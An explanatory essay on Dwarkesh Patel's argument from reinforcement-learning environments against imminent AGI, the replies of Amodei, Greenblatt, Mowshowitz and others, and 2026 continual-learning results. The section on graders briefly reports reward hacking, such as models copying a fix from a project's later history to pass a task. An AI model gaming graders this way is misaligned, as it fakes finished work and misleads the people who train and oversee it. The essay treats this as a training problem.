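# Dwarkesh Patel's argument from reinforcement-learning environments against imminent AGI

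## What are RL environments, and what did Patel conclude from them?

Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers and the heads of AI companies on his podcast. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay on his website, he argued against short timelines, the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within a few years. By AGI he meant AI that could completely automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs. His evidence was that AI companies were paying for large numbers of reinforcement-learning (RL) environments to train their models. These are simulated workplaces in which a model practises a particular skill, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel reasoned that if a company's models would soon learn such skills on the job, as a new employee does, the company would have little reason to buy these environments.

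In November 2026 Patel moved his forecast much closer, predicting superintelligence by 2030, but he still held that current models lack basic human learning abilities. His observation about how models learn should therefore be considered separately from the date he drew from it. Both depend on details of how models are trained.

### How a model acquires its skills

A large language model starts out with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pre-training, the developer trains it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, adjusting the weights to make the correct token more likely. This gives the model broad knowledge but little practice at completing long tasks.

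Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on more carefully selected material. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say developers mainly use it to update the model's knowledge, deepen its grasp of a subject and prepare it for heavy RL. (This is Dylan Patel, not Dwarkesh.) Developers also include records of earlier models working inside environments in the training data. Dwarkesh Patel uses "mid-training" more loosely, to mean the whole effort to build skills into a model, including RL.

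In RL, the model attempts a task instead of imitating text. A grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Patel's essay concerns RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where software can check whether an attempt succeeded. OpenAI's o1 model began this wave of training with mathematics and coding problems, and the labs have since extended the method to office work.

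### One environment, step by step

For a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered answers in early 2026 from 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build environments. One of their examples is a copy of Excel. The environment is the working spreadsheet program together with the actions open to the model, such as clicking a button or running code. A task adds an instruction and a grader. Training on one task goes roughly like this:

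1. The model receives a raw dataset and the instruction to create a pivot table showing revenue by region.
2. It makes many separate attempts, often 64 or 128. Each is a chain of reasoning and actions that ends in a finished sheet, and some of the sheets are wrong.
3. The grader compares each sheet with a reference solution and gives it a score. Where a task has no single right answer, another language model can do the grading against a written rubric.
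4. The algorithm compares the scores and adjusts the weights so that the successful attempts become more typical of the model.

The comparison in the last step is useful only if some attempts succeed and others fail. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted the model to pass a task at least 2–3% of the time at the start. A task may be worth dropping once the pass rate reaches about 70%. A single copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, so most of the ongoing work is writing tasks and graders.

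Graders are hard to get right because models find ways to score well without doing the work, a problem known as reward hacking. In a coding task, a model may look through the project's later history and copy the fix. Interviewees consistently said their main test of quality was resistance to reward hacking, and one founder said that achieving this takes many rounds of revision. Training a skill into a model is therefore expensive, because someone has to know the job, write the tasks, decide what counts as success and close the loopholes.

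### The trade in environments

By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 companies selling environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. Older suppliers of human-labelled data, such as Mercor and Surge, had also entered the business, and the labs were building environments in-house. OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic was working with more than a dozen sellers. According to a September 2025 report in The Information, which Barber and Denain cite, Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

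| What the lab pays for | Typical cost | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | one interviewee of Barber and Denain |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Computing power to train on one task | about $2,400 | the seller Mechanize, cited by Barber and Denain |
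| A seller's contract with a lab | often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |

In October 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) described a startup that builds RL environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said that four of the top five closed-source US labs were paying customers and that annualized revenue had passed the mid-eight figures, or roughly $50 million, with a staff of nine. He estimated that his environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful, because models outgrow the old ones. Scale AI, a large data supplier, had written in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments. These figures come from sellers, but they suggest that labs kept buying specialized practice for their models well after Patel's essay appeared.

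The spending is still small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected 2026 computing budget for research and development at around $19 billion.

### From continual learning to expert data

Patel was already worried about the underlying problem before he wrote about environments. In a June 2025 essay, he described spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, with tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. He rated the results five out of ten, but the low starting level bothered him less than the lack of improvement. A model could pick up his taste within a session, after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost all of this when the session ended. It lacked continual learning, the ability of a deployed model to keep learning from its work and retain what it learns.

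Patel compared refining a written prompt for a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play and fails, and the teacher adds to the notes. No one would learn the saxophone this way. He did not think RL solved this problem. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, and they would not have done so if he had needed to build a separate RL environment for each part of their work. He considered a model that sets itself practice problems after receiving feedback, but thought this sounded very hard to do.

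In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (August 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge raised a similar worry, arguing that much of the progress forecasters credit to better algorithms comes from better data. The open model Qwen3 has practically the same architecture as the older Llama 2 but performs vastly better, which he attributed almost entirely to larger datasets aimed at the abilities that people measure. At the frontier, such gains relied on billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts for questions, worked answers and custom environments.

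This reminded Millidge of expert systems, earlier programs in which specialists' reasoning was coded by hand. If frontier models need so much expert effort, he wrote, they still lack "the critical core of learning" that a real AGI must have. He presented this as a slight shift towards longer timelines and warned that the post rested on experience rather than detailed evidence. He also proposed a test in which old and new model designs would be trained on old and new data, with computing power held fixed. The Dwarkesh Podcast site later published a similar experiment comparing designs and datasets from 2019 with modern ones. On a simple reading, which the write-up calls naive, better data accounted for most of the progress in pre-training over that period. The experiment supports Millidge's view that data is important, but it did not cover RL, so it leaves open whether frontier models lack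 the core of learning he described.

### The argument of December 2025

Patel quoted Millidge's passage at length and turned the worry into a dilemma. Spelled out as premises, it runs:

1. AI labs are paying to build many particular skills into their models before release.
2. People need no such rehearsal, because they pick up new software and an office's ways of working as they go.
3. Either models will soon learn on the job in this self-directed way, or they will not.
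4. If they will, training the skills in advance ("pre-baking", in Patel's word) is pointless.
5. If they will not, AGI is not imminent, because jobs consist largely of skills and context that nobody can specify beforehand.

Patel draws two claims from this. The first is about consistency. He says he is confused by people who have short timelines and are also enthusiastic about the current scale-up of RL, since a human-like learner would soon make that approach obsolete. Even if he is right, his point doesn't imply a date for AGI, because someone could accept it and give up their enthusiasm for RL while still expecting AGI in two years.

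Patel's other claim is that the labs expect their models to remain poor at generalization (doing well on tasks unlike those in training) and at on-the-job learning. He infers this because the labs know their own models better than outsiders do and keep building in skills one by one. His forecast depends on this claim, but it is the less well supported of the two. At the prices above, a lab could sensibly buy environments even if it had no idea whether on-the-job learning was two years off or eight.

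Premise 4 is also too strong, and Patel partly concedes this. He grants that it makes sense to train models centrally, once, to use common tools such as browsers and terminals, rather than have every copy learn them again for each customer. But he replies that people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company and one context. That seems right, but his concession weakens some of his evidence. Browsers, Slack and Excel, which make up much of what the sellers offer, are common tools, and a lab could want its models trained on them in advance even if it expected the models to learn everything else at work.

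### Robots, macrophages and PowerPoint

Much of the essay's persuasiveness comes from three cases. In robotics, Patel points out that a person with very little training can do useful work with today's robots by remote control. He concludes that the hardware is good enough and that robots lack a system that learns to use it as quickly as a person does. Without one, companies have to go into a thousand different homes to collect examples of handling dishes and folding laundry. The case does show that hardware is not the main obstacle. It is less certain that the gap is in the algorithms, as Patel says, because the human operator already has decades of experience moving objects.

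The macrophage example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist, who expected AGI to take a long time, was asked what AI would struggle with. She described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or just looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel does not dispute this, but he objects that the training would cover only one small task, given how one laboratory prepares its slides, and that each new task or laboratory would need its own training. He argues that human workers are valuable because their employers don't have to build separate training for each of these cases.

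At the prices paid for RL environments, two hundred tasks for one skill would cost roughly $40,000 to $400,000 to write, and training on them would take about $480,000 more in computing power. A simple image classifier would cost far less. But Patel counts a hundred things a day that call for judgment or for context learned on the job, and they change from one day to the next. It would be absurd to spend such sums on teaching a model the habits of a single office, though they are reasonable for a program that millions of people use.

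Patel brings up PowerPoint to answer people who defend RL as a route to an automated AI researcher, which would then work out human-like learning by itself. If that were the plan, he says, the labs would not need to teach their models to make slides like a consultant. The labs' purchases do fit his description, since Barber and Denain found that enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports and generating slides from a brief, were a major area of growth. But one founder they interviewed said labs choose tasks that are valuable and easy to measure, and office work is both. So a lab that wants revenue this year would buy slide-making environments whatever it believed about AGI.

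### The missing scaling law

Patel also objected that people were using the prestige of pre-training's scaling trend to justify optimism about RLVR. In pre-training, a model's prediction error fell along a predictable, publicly known curve as computing power grew over many orders of magnitude, but he said RLVR had no well-fitted public trend. The best outside estimate he knew of, by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, was that RL computing would have to grow about 1,000,000-fold to give a gain like the step from one GPT generation to the next.

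Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), started from two graphs that OpenAI had published with o1. Both plot the model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest, against computing power on a logarithmic scale. In one, the extra computing power goes into inference, letting the trained model think for longer, and a 100-fold increase raises the score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, it goes into RL training, and the same increase raises the score only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or a 10,000-fold increase. A later graph for OpenAI's o3 model agreed fairly well, with a 10,000-fold increase in RL computing power raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

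The remaining step links this to GPT generations. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pre-training computing of the one before. Two earlier estimates, by Jones and by Epoch AI, had put the gain from a 100-fold increase in training as equal to that from a 1,000-fold increase in inference. A thousand is three orders of magnitude, and RL needs twice as many, so Ord arrived at six:

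100× pre-training ≈ 10³× inference ≈ 10⁶× RL

Ord attributes the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025, despite RL's inefficiency, to RL having started as a tiny fraction of total training compute. While RL uses perhaps 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase adds only about a tenth to the total cost of training. He estimated that RL had already grown about a million-fold while at most doubling that cost. Once RL matches pre-training, as it appeared to do with xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, further growth multiplies the total cost. Another million-fold increase would require replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase before the easy gains ended.

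Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepted much of this but advised caution about the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, there were few data points, and better algorithms can change the slope. In one study at much smaller scale, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. The slope has a large effect because it enters Ord's calculation as an exponent. If the RL slope were twice as steep as in the o1 graph, the same arithmetic would give a factor of 1,000 rather than 1,000,000.

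The labs have offered reassurance but few numbers. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), the head of Anthropic said that his company saw performance rise log-linearly with RL training on a wide variety of tasks, as other companies had reported for mathematics contests. But Ord also assumed log-linear growth, in which each equal gain requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. The slope of the line is still an open question, and Amodei did not give it. Ord's figure of a million is best read as a rough extrapolation from a few OpenAI graphs, and Patel's narrower complaint about the lack of a public trend still held at that point.

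### Patel's forecast in 2025

None of this yields a date, and Patel estimated his dates more loosely. In June 2025 he said he would bet at even odds on 2028 for an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing up receipts and invoices, and on 2032 for one that learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. He saw no obvious way to add such learning to current models, but seven years seemed to him a long time because GPT-1 had appeared only seven years earlier.

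Patel's December forecast was similar. He expected AGI "in the next decade or two" and thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He expected it to develop gradually rather than in a single breakthrough. Some lab would probably release a weak version in 2026, its rivals would copy it, and it would keep improving, as in-context learning (adapting to material in the model's current input) had since GPT-3. He expected real progress on continual learning and AI revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, but thought much knowledge work would still not be automated.

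Patel thought that billions of AI workers able to pool what each had learned would matter more than most people imagined. He was also unsure of his dates. In June he had called his probability distributions "super wide", and he considered a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 a plausible outcome worth preparing for.

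## How did people who expect AGI soon reply?

People who expected AGI sooner than Patel mostly accepted his description of what the labs were buying but disputed his conclusions. Some of their replies predate the December essay, because he had already raised the problem of continual learning in June 2025. In February 2026, Patel put the argument about environments to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The critics' own forecasts varied. Amodei had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that AI at the level he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, gave a median of about 2032 for radical change, the same year Patel had given for an AI that learns on the job.

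### Training once for every customer

The simplest reply is that even if a model could learn a skill at work, a lab might find it cheaper to train the skill once than to have the model learn it again at every firm. To use invented numbers, an environment might cost $200,000, while a model that can learn on the job might need $500 worth of computing and supervision to pick up the same skill at one firm.

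| Skill (all figures invented) | Firms that need it | Training in advance | Learning on the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using a common spreadsheet program | 5,000 | $200,000 | $2.5 million |
| Reading one laboratory's slides | 1 | $200,000 | $500 |

The two methods cost the same at 400 firms. In the spreadsheet case, the lab buys the environment even though it already has a model that learns as an employee does. Training in advance can therefore be worthwhile even when models can learn on the job, so the dilemma fails.

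The laboratory case supports Patel and fits his reply about firm-specific skills. Nobody would spend $200,000 on one laboratory's slides, so if the model can't learn to read them on its own, a person keeps the job. The strength of that reply depends on how much of a typical job consists of skills that, on these numbers, fewer than 400 firms share, and Patel did not estimate how much that is.

Patel later granted, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), that labs can spread the cost of training over many users. He also considered the cost of running a model that had learned at one firm, which moves the break-even point. A chip runs a model efficiently only when it handles many requests at once with the same weights, and he put the efficient number above 2,400 for a model like DeepSeek V3. If a firm's knowledge sits in its own full copy of the weights, only that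 firm's requests can share the chip. A large company might generate enough of them, but a single user could need 100 times as much computing per request. Small add-on sets of weights might avoid the problem. Without them, the $500 in the example leaves out a running cost, and a small laboratory would be among the last customers to get its own model.

An environment that pays for itself within months is worth buying whatever the lab expects to happen in three years. Jerry Wu estimates that models outgrow Halluminate's environments within months, so his customers presumably expect quick returns. Their purchases are decent evidence that they don't expect human-like learning in the next few quarters, but weak evidence about what they expect in 2029.

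### Environments as a route to generalization

Amodei gave a different reason for buying environments. In an interview, Patel put to him a version of the argument that Patel loosely credited to Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL. In this version, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom environments to learn PowerPoint. Amodei replied that Anthropic wants enough variety in RL for the model to generalize and does not aim to teach every possible skill, just as it does not try to show a model every way of putting words together in pre-training.

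Amodei compared RL's progress to the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. He recalled that GPT-1 trained on roughly a billion words, largely fan fiction, and that getting better at that kind of text didn't help it much with other kinds. GPT-2 trained on a much broader collection, gathered from links on Reddit, and began to generalize. Amodei remembered giving it a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern. It was in effect doing a linear regression, imperfectly, though it had never seen that exact problem. He thinks RL is following the same path, from math contests to code and now to many other tasks.

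If this reply is right, Patel can't infer from the purchases that labs expect their models to keep generalizing poorly. A lab that hoped to build a general learner through broad practice would buy much the same copies of Slack and Excel as a lab that had given up on building one.

But Amodei's answer is largely a forecast by analogy. He said that models already generalize substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no measurements. The analogy is also weak on data supply, because OpenAI could collect GPT-2's text from the web, whereas someone has to build each RL task and its grader. In June 2025 Patel had quoted Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, comparing the shortage of practice data to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980.

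Patel also objected that Amodei's emphasis on checkable tasks suggested he doubted that models would generalize, since people become good at things whether or not anyone can score them. Amodei conceded that his remaining doubt was about generalization to tasks that are hard to check. He was very confident about coding, and slightly less confident about planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel.

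He made a larger concession about sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner gains from each example. Models train on trillions of tokens, far more than a person ever sees, and he called the difference "a genuine puzzle", though he guessed that it probably doesn't matter. In June 2026, Patel estimated that a person taking in about 2,000 words an hour reaches around 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He described the gap as close to a million-fold, which fits the top of his range for models. Even the bottom of that range gives a factor of about 50,000.

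Amodei's tentative explanation was that training a model does some of the work that evolution did for people. A brain starts life with its regions already connected to particular inputs, whereas a model starts from random weights. He placed the stages of a model's learning between the human ones, roughly like this:

evolution → **pre-training and RL** → long-term human learning → **in-context learning** → short-term human learning

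On this view, wasteful training doesn't imply that the finished model is a poor learner, just as the slowness of evolution doesn't make people slow to learn. Patel asked why anyone would pay to teach a model Slack if in-context learning already made it an efficient learner. Amodei answered with his point about breadth. Neither could settle the question by analogy, because the answer depends on how well a finished model learns from the material in its context.

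### The codebase and the video editor

Amodei thought in-context learning might be enough. People starting a programming job may need six months to understand the codebase, but a coding agent reads it into its context and starts work. He said that some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code themselves, and that unfamiliarity with the codebase was not among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

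Patel replied that programming is unusual because much of what a programmer needs to know is already written down in the codebase, and he doubted that many other jobs have such a record. Amodei took this as a partial concession, because it implies that a model with the right material in its context has what the human had to learn on the job. That seems right for programming, but it leaves open who would write down the equivalent for a job in which most of the knowledge is in people's heads.

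Patel asked when an AI would match one of his video editors six months into the job. Over many months, his editors learn what his audience likes, what he likes and which trade-offs he prefers. Amodei described a model with general control of a computer that would study the earlier interviews and edit history, read reactions on Twitter, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He said this depended on models becoming more reliable at using computers. Patel didn't think that would be enough. By then he rated models at perhaps seven out of ten for picking clips from a transcript, up from five for such tasks in June 2025, but he still couldn't help them improve the way he could with an employee.

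Amodei and Patel also disagreed about how much a context can hold. Amodei said that a million tokens could amount to days or weeks of human reading, and that longer contexts were an engineering problem. A lab has to train the model on long inputs and find enough chip memory to store a record of everything the model has read. Patel pointed out that contexts had grown from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo and then stayed in roughly the same range for two years, and that users report worse results when contexts get much longer. He suggested that six months of experience might take 10 million or 100 million tokens. His later figure of 2,000 words an hour gives only about two million words for six months of eight-hour working days, but that leaves out the pictures and sound that make up most of a video editor's work.

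Amodei gave these odds and dates in February 2026:

| Forecast | Amodei's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| A "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years | 90% at one point in the interview, 95–99% at another |
| The same, within one to three years | a hunch, about 50/50 |
| An AI as good as Patel's editor after six months | at about the same time as the "geniuses" |
| Continual learning in a single model | "a good chance" within one or two years |

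Amodei did not make the first two forecasts depend on the last. He thought that pre-training, RL and in-context learning might be enough to produce the "geniuses", and that they would at least produce trillions of dollars in revenue. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, a 2025 reply to Patel's June essay, went further and argued that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. But it counts existing models as AGI, so part of the disagreement is over what the term means. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, however, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck.

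### Can notes replace learning?

A related reply is that a model can keep written notes between sessions. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory together can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. This would avoid a common failure in which a model loses older abilities when its weights are updated on new material.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), thought that Patel had given up on notes too early. A few rewritten paragraphs had been enough to teach a model Patel's taste for one session, so Mowshowitz suggested saving a set of such rewrites and loading them at the start of each new session. Patel had also complained that Claude Code would undo a hard-won optimization once the session's summary no longer included the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason in a code comment, as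 human programmers do, though he hadn't checked that this worked.

He added that people underestimate how much time and money it takes to train a person. Many employees take years to become profitable, and an American doctor goes through college, medical school and a subsidized residency. Few firms have put comparable effort into fitting a model to one role, partly because a better model will soon be released. This weakens Patel's contrast between people, who pick things up as they work, and models, which need training beforehand, but the contrast still holds to some extent. A doctor who moves to a new hospital learns its software and routines without going back to medical school.

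Mowshowitz returned to the subject after the Amodei interview, betting that a current Claude model could do most of a video editor's tasks if it received as much human attention over six months as a new editor would, along with extensive notes and continued supervision. He also asked what would happen to anything a model learned while in use if a new model replaced it every two months. Notes have an advantage because a firm can give them to the new model.

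Patel was not persuaded. In August 2026 he repeated his saxophone comparison, arguing that even endlessly refined notes would not let a beginner play well on the first attempt. The comparison is convincing for physical skills, which are hard to put into words, but less so for an editor's taste. A collection of good and bad cuts might convey that taste fairly well, as Patel's own experience with the rewritten paragraphs suggests. How much notes can teach probably varies from job to job.

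### Differences of degree

Greenblatt agreed with much of the June essay, including the usefulness of learning on the job. But in an objection that Mowshowitz reprinted, he argued that Patel had drawn too sharp a line between RL and human learning. Workers can tell from a colleague's reaction or from the result itself whether something went well, and they adjust. An AI company could run RL on the same signals. Greenblatt thought this would currently work less well than human learning because models judge their own work less reliably, especially when training pushes them to exploit any flaw in the judgment, and because they learn less from each update. He considered both to be quantitative problems on which AI was improving.

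Greenblatt thought that some fine-tuning and a little RL would handle Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had packaged this as an easy feature. He said the labs weren't already doing this because they had easier gains elsewhere. For most useful work in mid-2025, he said, the main obstacle was something other than learning. Models still couldn't match what a human software engineer does in three hours, typically because they were poor agents or got confused.

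Greenblatt also gave a reason to expect human-level learning to come late. He estimated that a brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, more than 3,000 times as many. If a model could learn as efficiently as a person, using similar amounts of computing, existing hardware would almost immediately produce something vastly superhuman. He expected labs to reach very high performance before that by cruder means, such as building many environments and teaching a skill once for all copies, and he thought AI would probably automate AI research first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied similarly. He gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028, while Patel gave even odds by 2032, because he expected AI to speed up the research. He imagined a clumsy start, with developers adding a fine-tuning run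 every week and later every day, partly on data from real work.

The weak point in Greenblatt's case is the claim of steady improvement. In the discussion of his comment, a reader asked for evidence that RL was becoming more sample-efficient, and the respondent conceded that there was no great public evidence of recent gains from better algorithms. A large enough difference of degree can also be decisive. Patel argued in 2026 that inefficient learning does not work for many skills. A model can attempt a spreadsheet task 128 times and compare the scores, but an election gives only one result, which may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun it thousands of times to find out which decision won it.

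Greenblatt's later view of environments is less optimistic than his reply might suggest. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, he disagreed with people who were arguing in September 2025 that labs had so far trained on poor environments and that good ones would bring a sudden jump in ability. He argued that better environments had probably driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024, so further improvement was already part of the trend. A steady trend consists of many advances that each feel like a big deal to the people working on them, and progress would slow without them.

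He did expect labs to spend heavily. A large AI company that put 5% of its 2025 spending into environments could easily spend $1 billion, which would buy a million environments at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000. He guessed that the computing to train on one hard software task cost between $10 and $1,000. He thought it reasonable to spend a similar amount on building the task, which a lab can reuse in later training runs.

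This makes the purchases much less informative than either side had assumed. Labs were buying environments throughout a period of fast progress, so the purchases don't show that progress is failing. They also don't mean a leap is coming. Greenblatt's trend would bring large changes even without one. He extrapolated that within three years AI would complete half of the month-long tasks that are self-contained and easy to check. He expected AI's usefulness in real work, the subject of Patel's argument, to lag behind.

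### Could practice teach a model how to learn?

A reader who commented on the December essay suggested that the advance training Patel cites as evidence against imminent AGI may be how models will acquire the missing ability. A model that practises in enough different environments may learn how to learn, as well as learning the skills themselves. GPT-3 is a precedent, because it was trained only to predict text but developed a striking ability to learn from examples in its input.

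The reader proposed testing whether models trained on more environments pick up new tasks faster once deployed, without further training. If they do, and the effect grows with the number of environments, the labs are on a path to on-the-job learning. If they don't, Patel is right and AI needs a different design.

The test has to measure improvement separately from the starting level. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model scores 55% on an unfamiliar task and 60% after ten corrections, while another goes from 40% to 60%. The second model learned more from the corrections, even though the first started with more useful skills. Patel's complaint was about improvement, so a higher starting score would not address it. The new tasks must also differ from anything in training, which is hard to guarantee when labs buy so many environments.

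Ordinary environments may not be enough. In the Excel example, the model is rewarded for one finished sheet and then starts afresh, so training doesn't encourage it to remember a manager's correction the next month. A lab could string many tasks together and reward improvement across them, but these longer exercises would cost more to build and run. The reader's hypothesis also doesn't imply that AGI will arrive soon. The reader says it probably fits Patel's forecast, since the labs might need another five to ten years.

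### Which premise each reply attacks

The weakest part of Patel's argument is his claim that on-the-job learning would make training in advance pointless, which the cost example alone refutes. His premise that AGI can't arrive before such learning does is stronger, because Amodei and Greenblatt oppose it mainly with forecasts.

| Reply | Premise it attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Training once is cheaper | If models will soon learn on the job, training in advance is pointless |
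| Environments are meant to produce generalization (Amodei) | Labs are paying to build in many particular skills |
| In-context learning may suffice (Amodei) | Without on-the-job learning, AGI is not imminent |
| People also need years of training (Mowshowitz) | People need no special rehearsal |
| The deficits are matters of degree (Greenblatt) | Models either will soon learn on the job or will not |
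| Labs can reach high performance by cruder means first (Greenblatt) | Without on-the-job learning, AGI is not imminent |
| Varied practice may teach models to learn (a reader) | If models will soon learn on the job, training in advance is pointless |

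## Did models learn new work more easily in 2026?

Amodei's case for buying environments depends on practice carrying over to unfamiliar work. Several research groups tested this in 2026, mostly on small open models, and found that it does to some extent. But they measured how well a model does when it is first given a new task, while Patel's complaint was that models don't improve after that.

### Practice in more environments

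*EnvFactory* (2026) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, to use software tools. It trained each size on 50, 75 and 85 environments, first by imitation of worked examples and then by RL. It then tested them on BFCL-v3, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right software functions over several turns of conversation. All three sizes scored higher with each increase in the number of environments.

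Going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, which the researchers took as a sign of diminishing returns. That inference is weak because the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10. The smaller sets probably also contained fewer tasks, so some of the improvement may come from the amount of practice rather than its variety.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) offers tentative evidence of transfer between subjects. One version of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, and another on 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four environments. The second version did better on mathematics benchmarks, despite being trained on code. It was also more likely to solve coding problems at least once in ten attempts. But the training differed both in the number of environments and in whether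 the problems were synthetic, so the variety of environments may not explain all of the improvement.

Results from small models may understate what the big labs get from the same method. In *EnvScaler* (2026), imitation training in synthetic environments raised the scores of three models by an average of 8.67 points on multi-turn BFCL, 4.29 on Tau-Bench and 11.57 on ACEBench-Agent, all tests of tool use. RL added further gains, but less evenly. The smaller models explored poorly, were more vulnerable to noisy rewards, and learned strategies that did not work well in unseen environments.

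*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks under fixed rules from building environments with different rules, and notes that language agents' performance often collapses when the rules change. Hundreds of tasks in one copy of Excel only give a model practice under fixed rules, while an employee who changes firms has to work under different ones.

All these scores describe skill on arrival. They leave open whether varied practice also teaches a model how to learn.

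### Measuring improvement on the job

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) came closer to what Patel was asking about. The benchmark, published in June, covers six domains, including software engineering, sales forecasting, poker and disease outbreaks. In each, a system works through a series of problems with a shared hidden structure that it can discover only by doing the work. Two or three experts reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

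In one task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

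To separate learning from prior skill, the researchers ran each system twice, once with its experience of earlier problems and once with a fresh start on every problem. They then calculated:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

Suppose a system scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience. It has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system in the study gained about the same percentage.

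| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notes written by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
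| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes written by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

So models do learn from experience within a context, but they capture less than half of the available benefit. Replacing the full history with notes the model wrote itself reduced the gain for both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which is evidence against the idea that such notes can replace learning. Asawa and colleagues found that systems often kept relying on early mistaken assumptions even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

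Some stronger models learned less than weaker ones. With the whole history in context, Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 also gained less than Sonnet 4.6, although their margins of error overlap. This supports Patel's view that general ability and learning from experience are partly separate.

The best system improved clearly at sales forecasting and mapping radio channels, but barely at poker, epidemiological studies or work in a codebase. In the codebase, the model may have failed to learn, or, as Amodei argued, it may have already learned from reading the code most of what it would have learned from experience.

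The 25.4% is a share of the maximum possible gain, so it doesn't measure the gap between the system and a person. The series had tens of problems, far less work than six months in a job. The study also left out methods that update a model's weights, and the labs have since released stronger models than those it tested.

### What the labs released

Patel had predicted that in 2026 labs would release something they called continual learning. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas went further and predicted that the problem would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year.

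Memory systems were the products that came closest to learning new work. OpenAI introduced "dreaming", which, as the newsletter writer heeki describes it, automatically curates and updates what ChatGPT remembers about a user. It aims to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and replace outdated information. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that being able to keep notes in files improved the model's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved the play of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. This suggests that models are getting better at using notes, but the result comes from one game, and the model's weights did not change during play.

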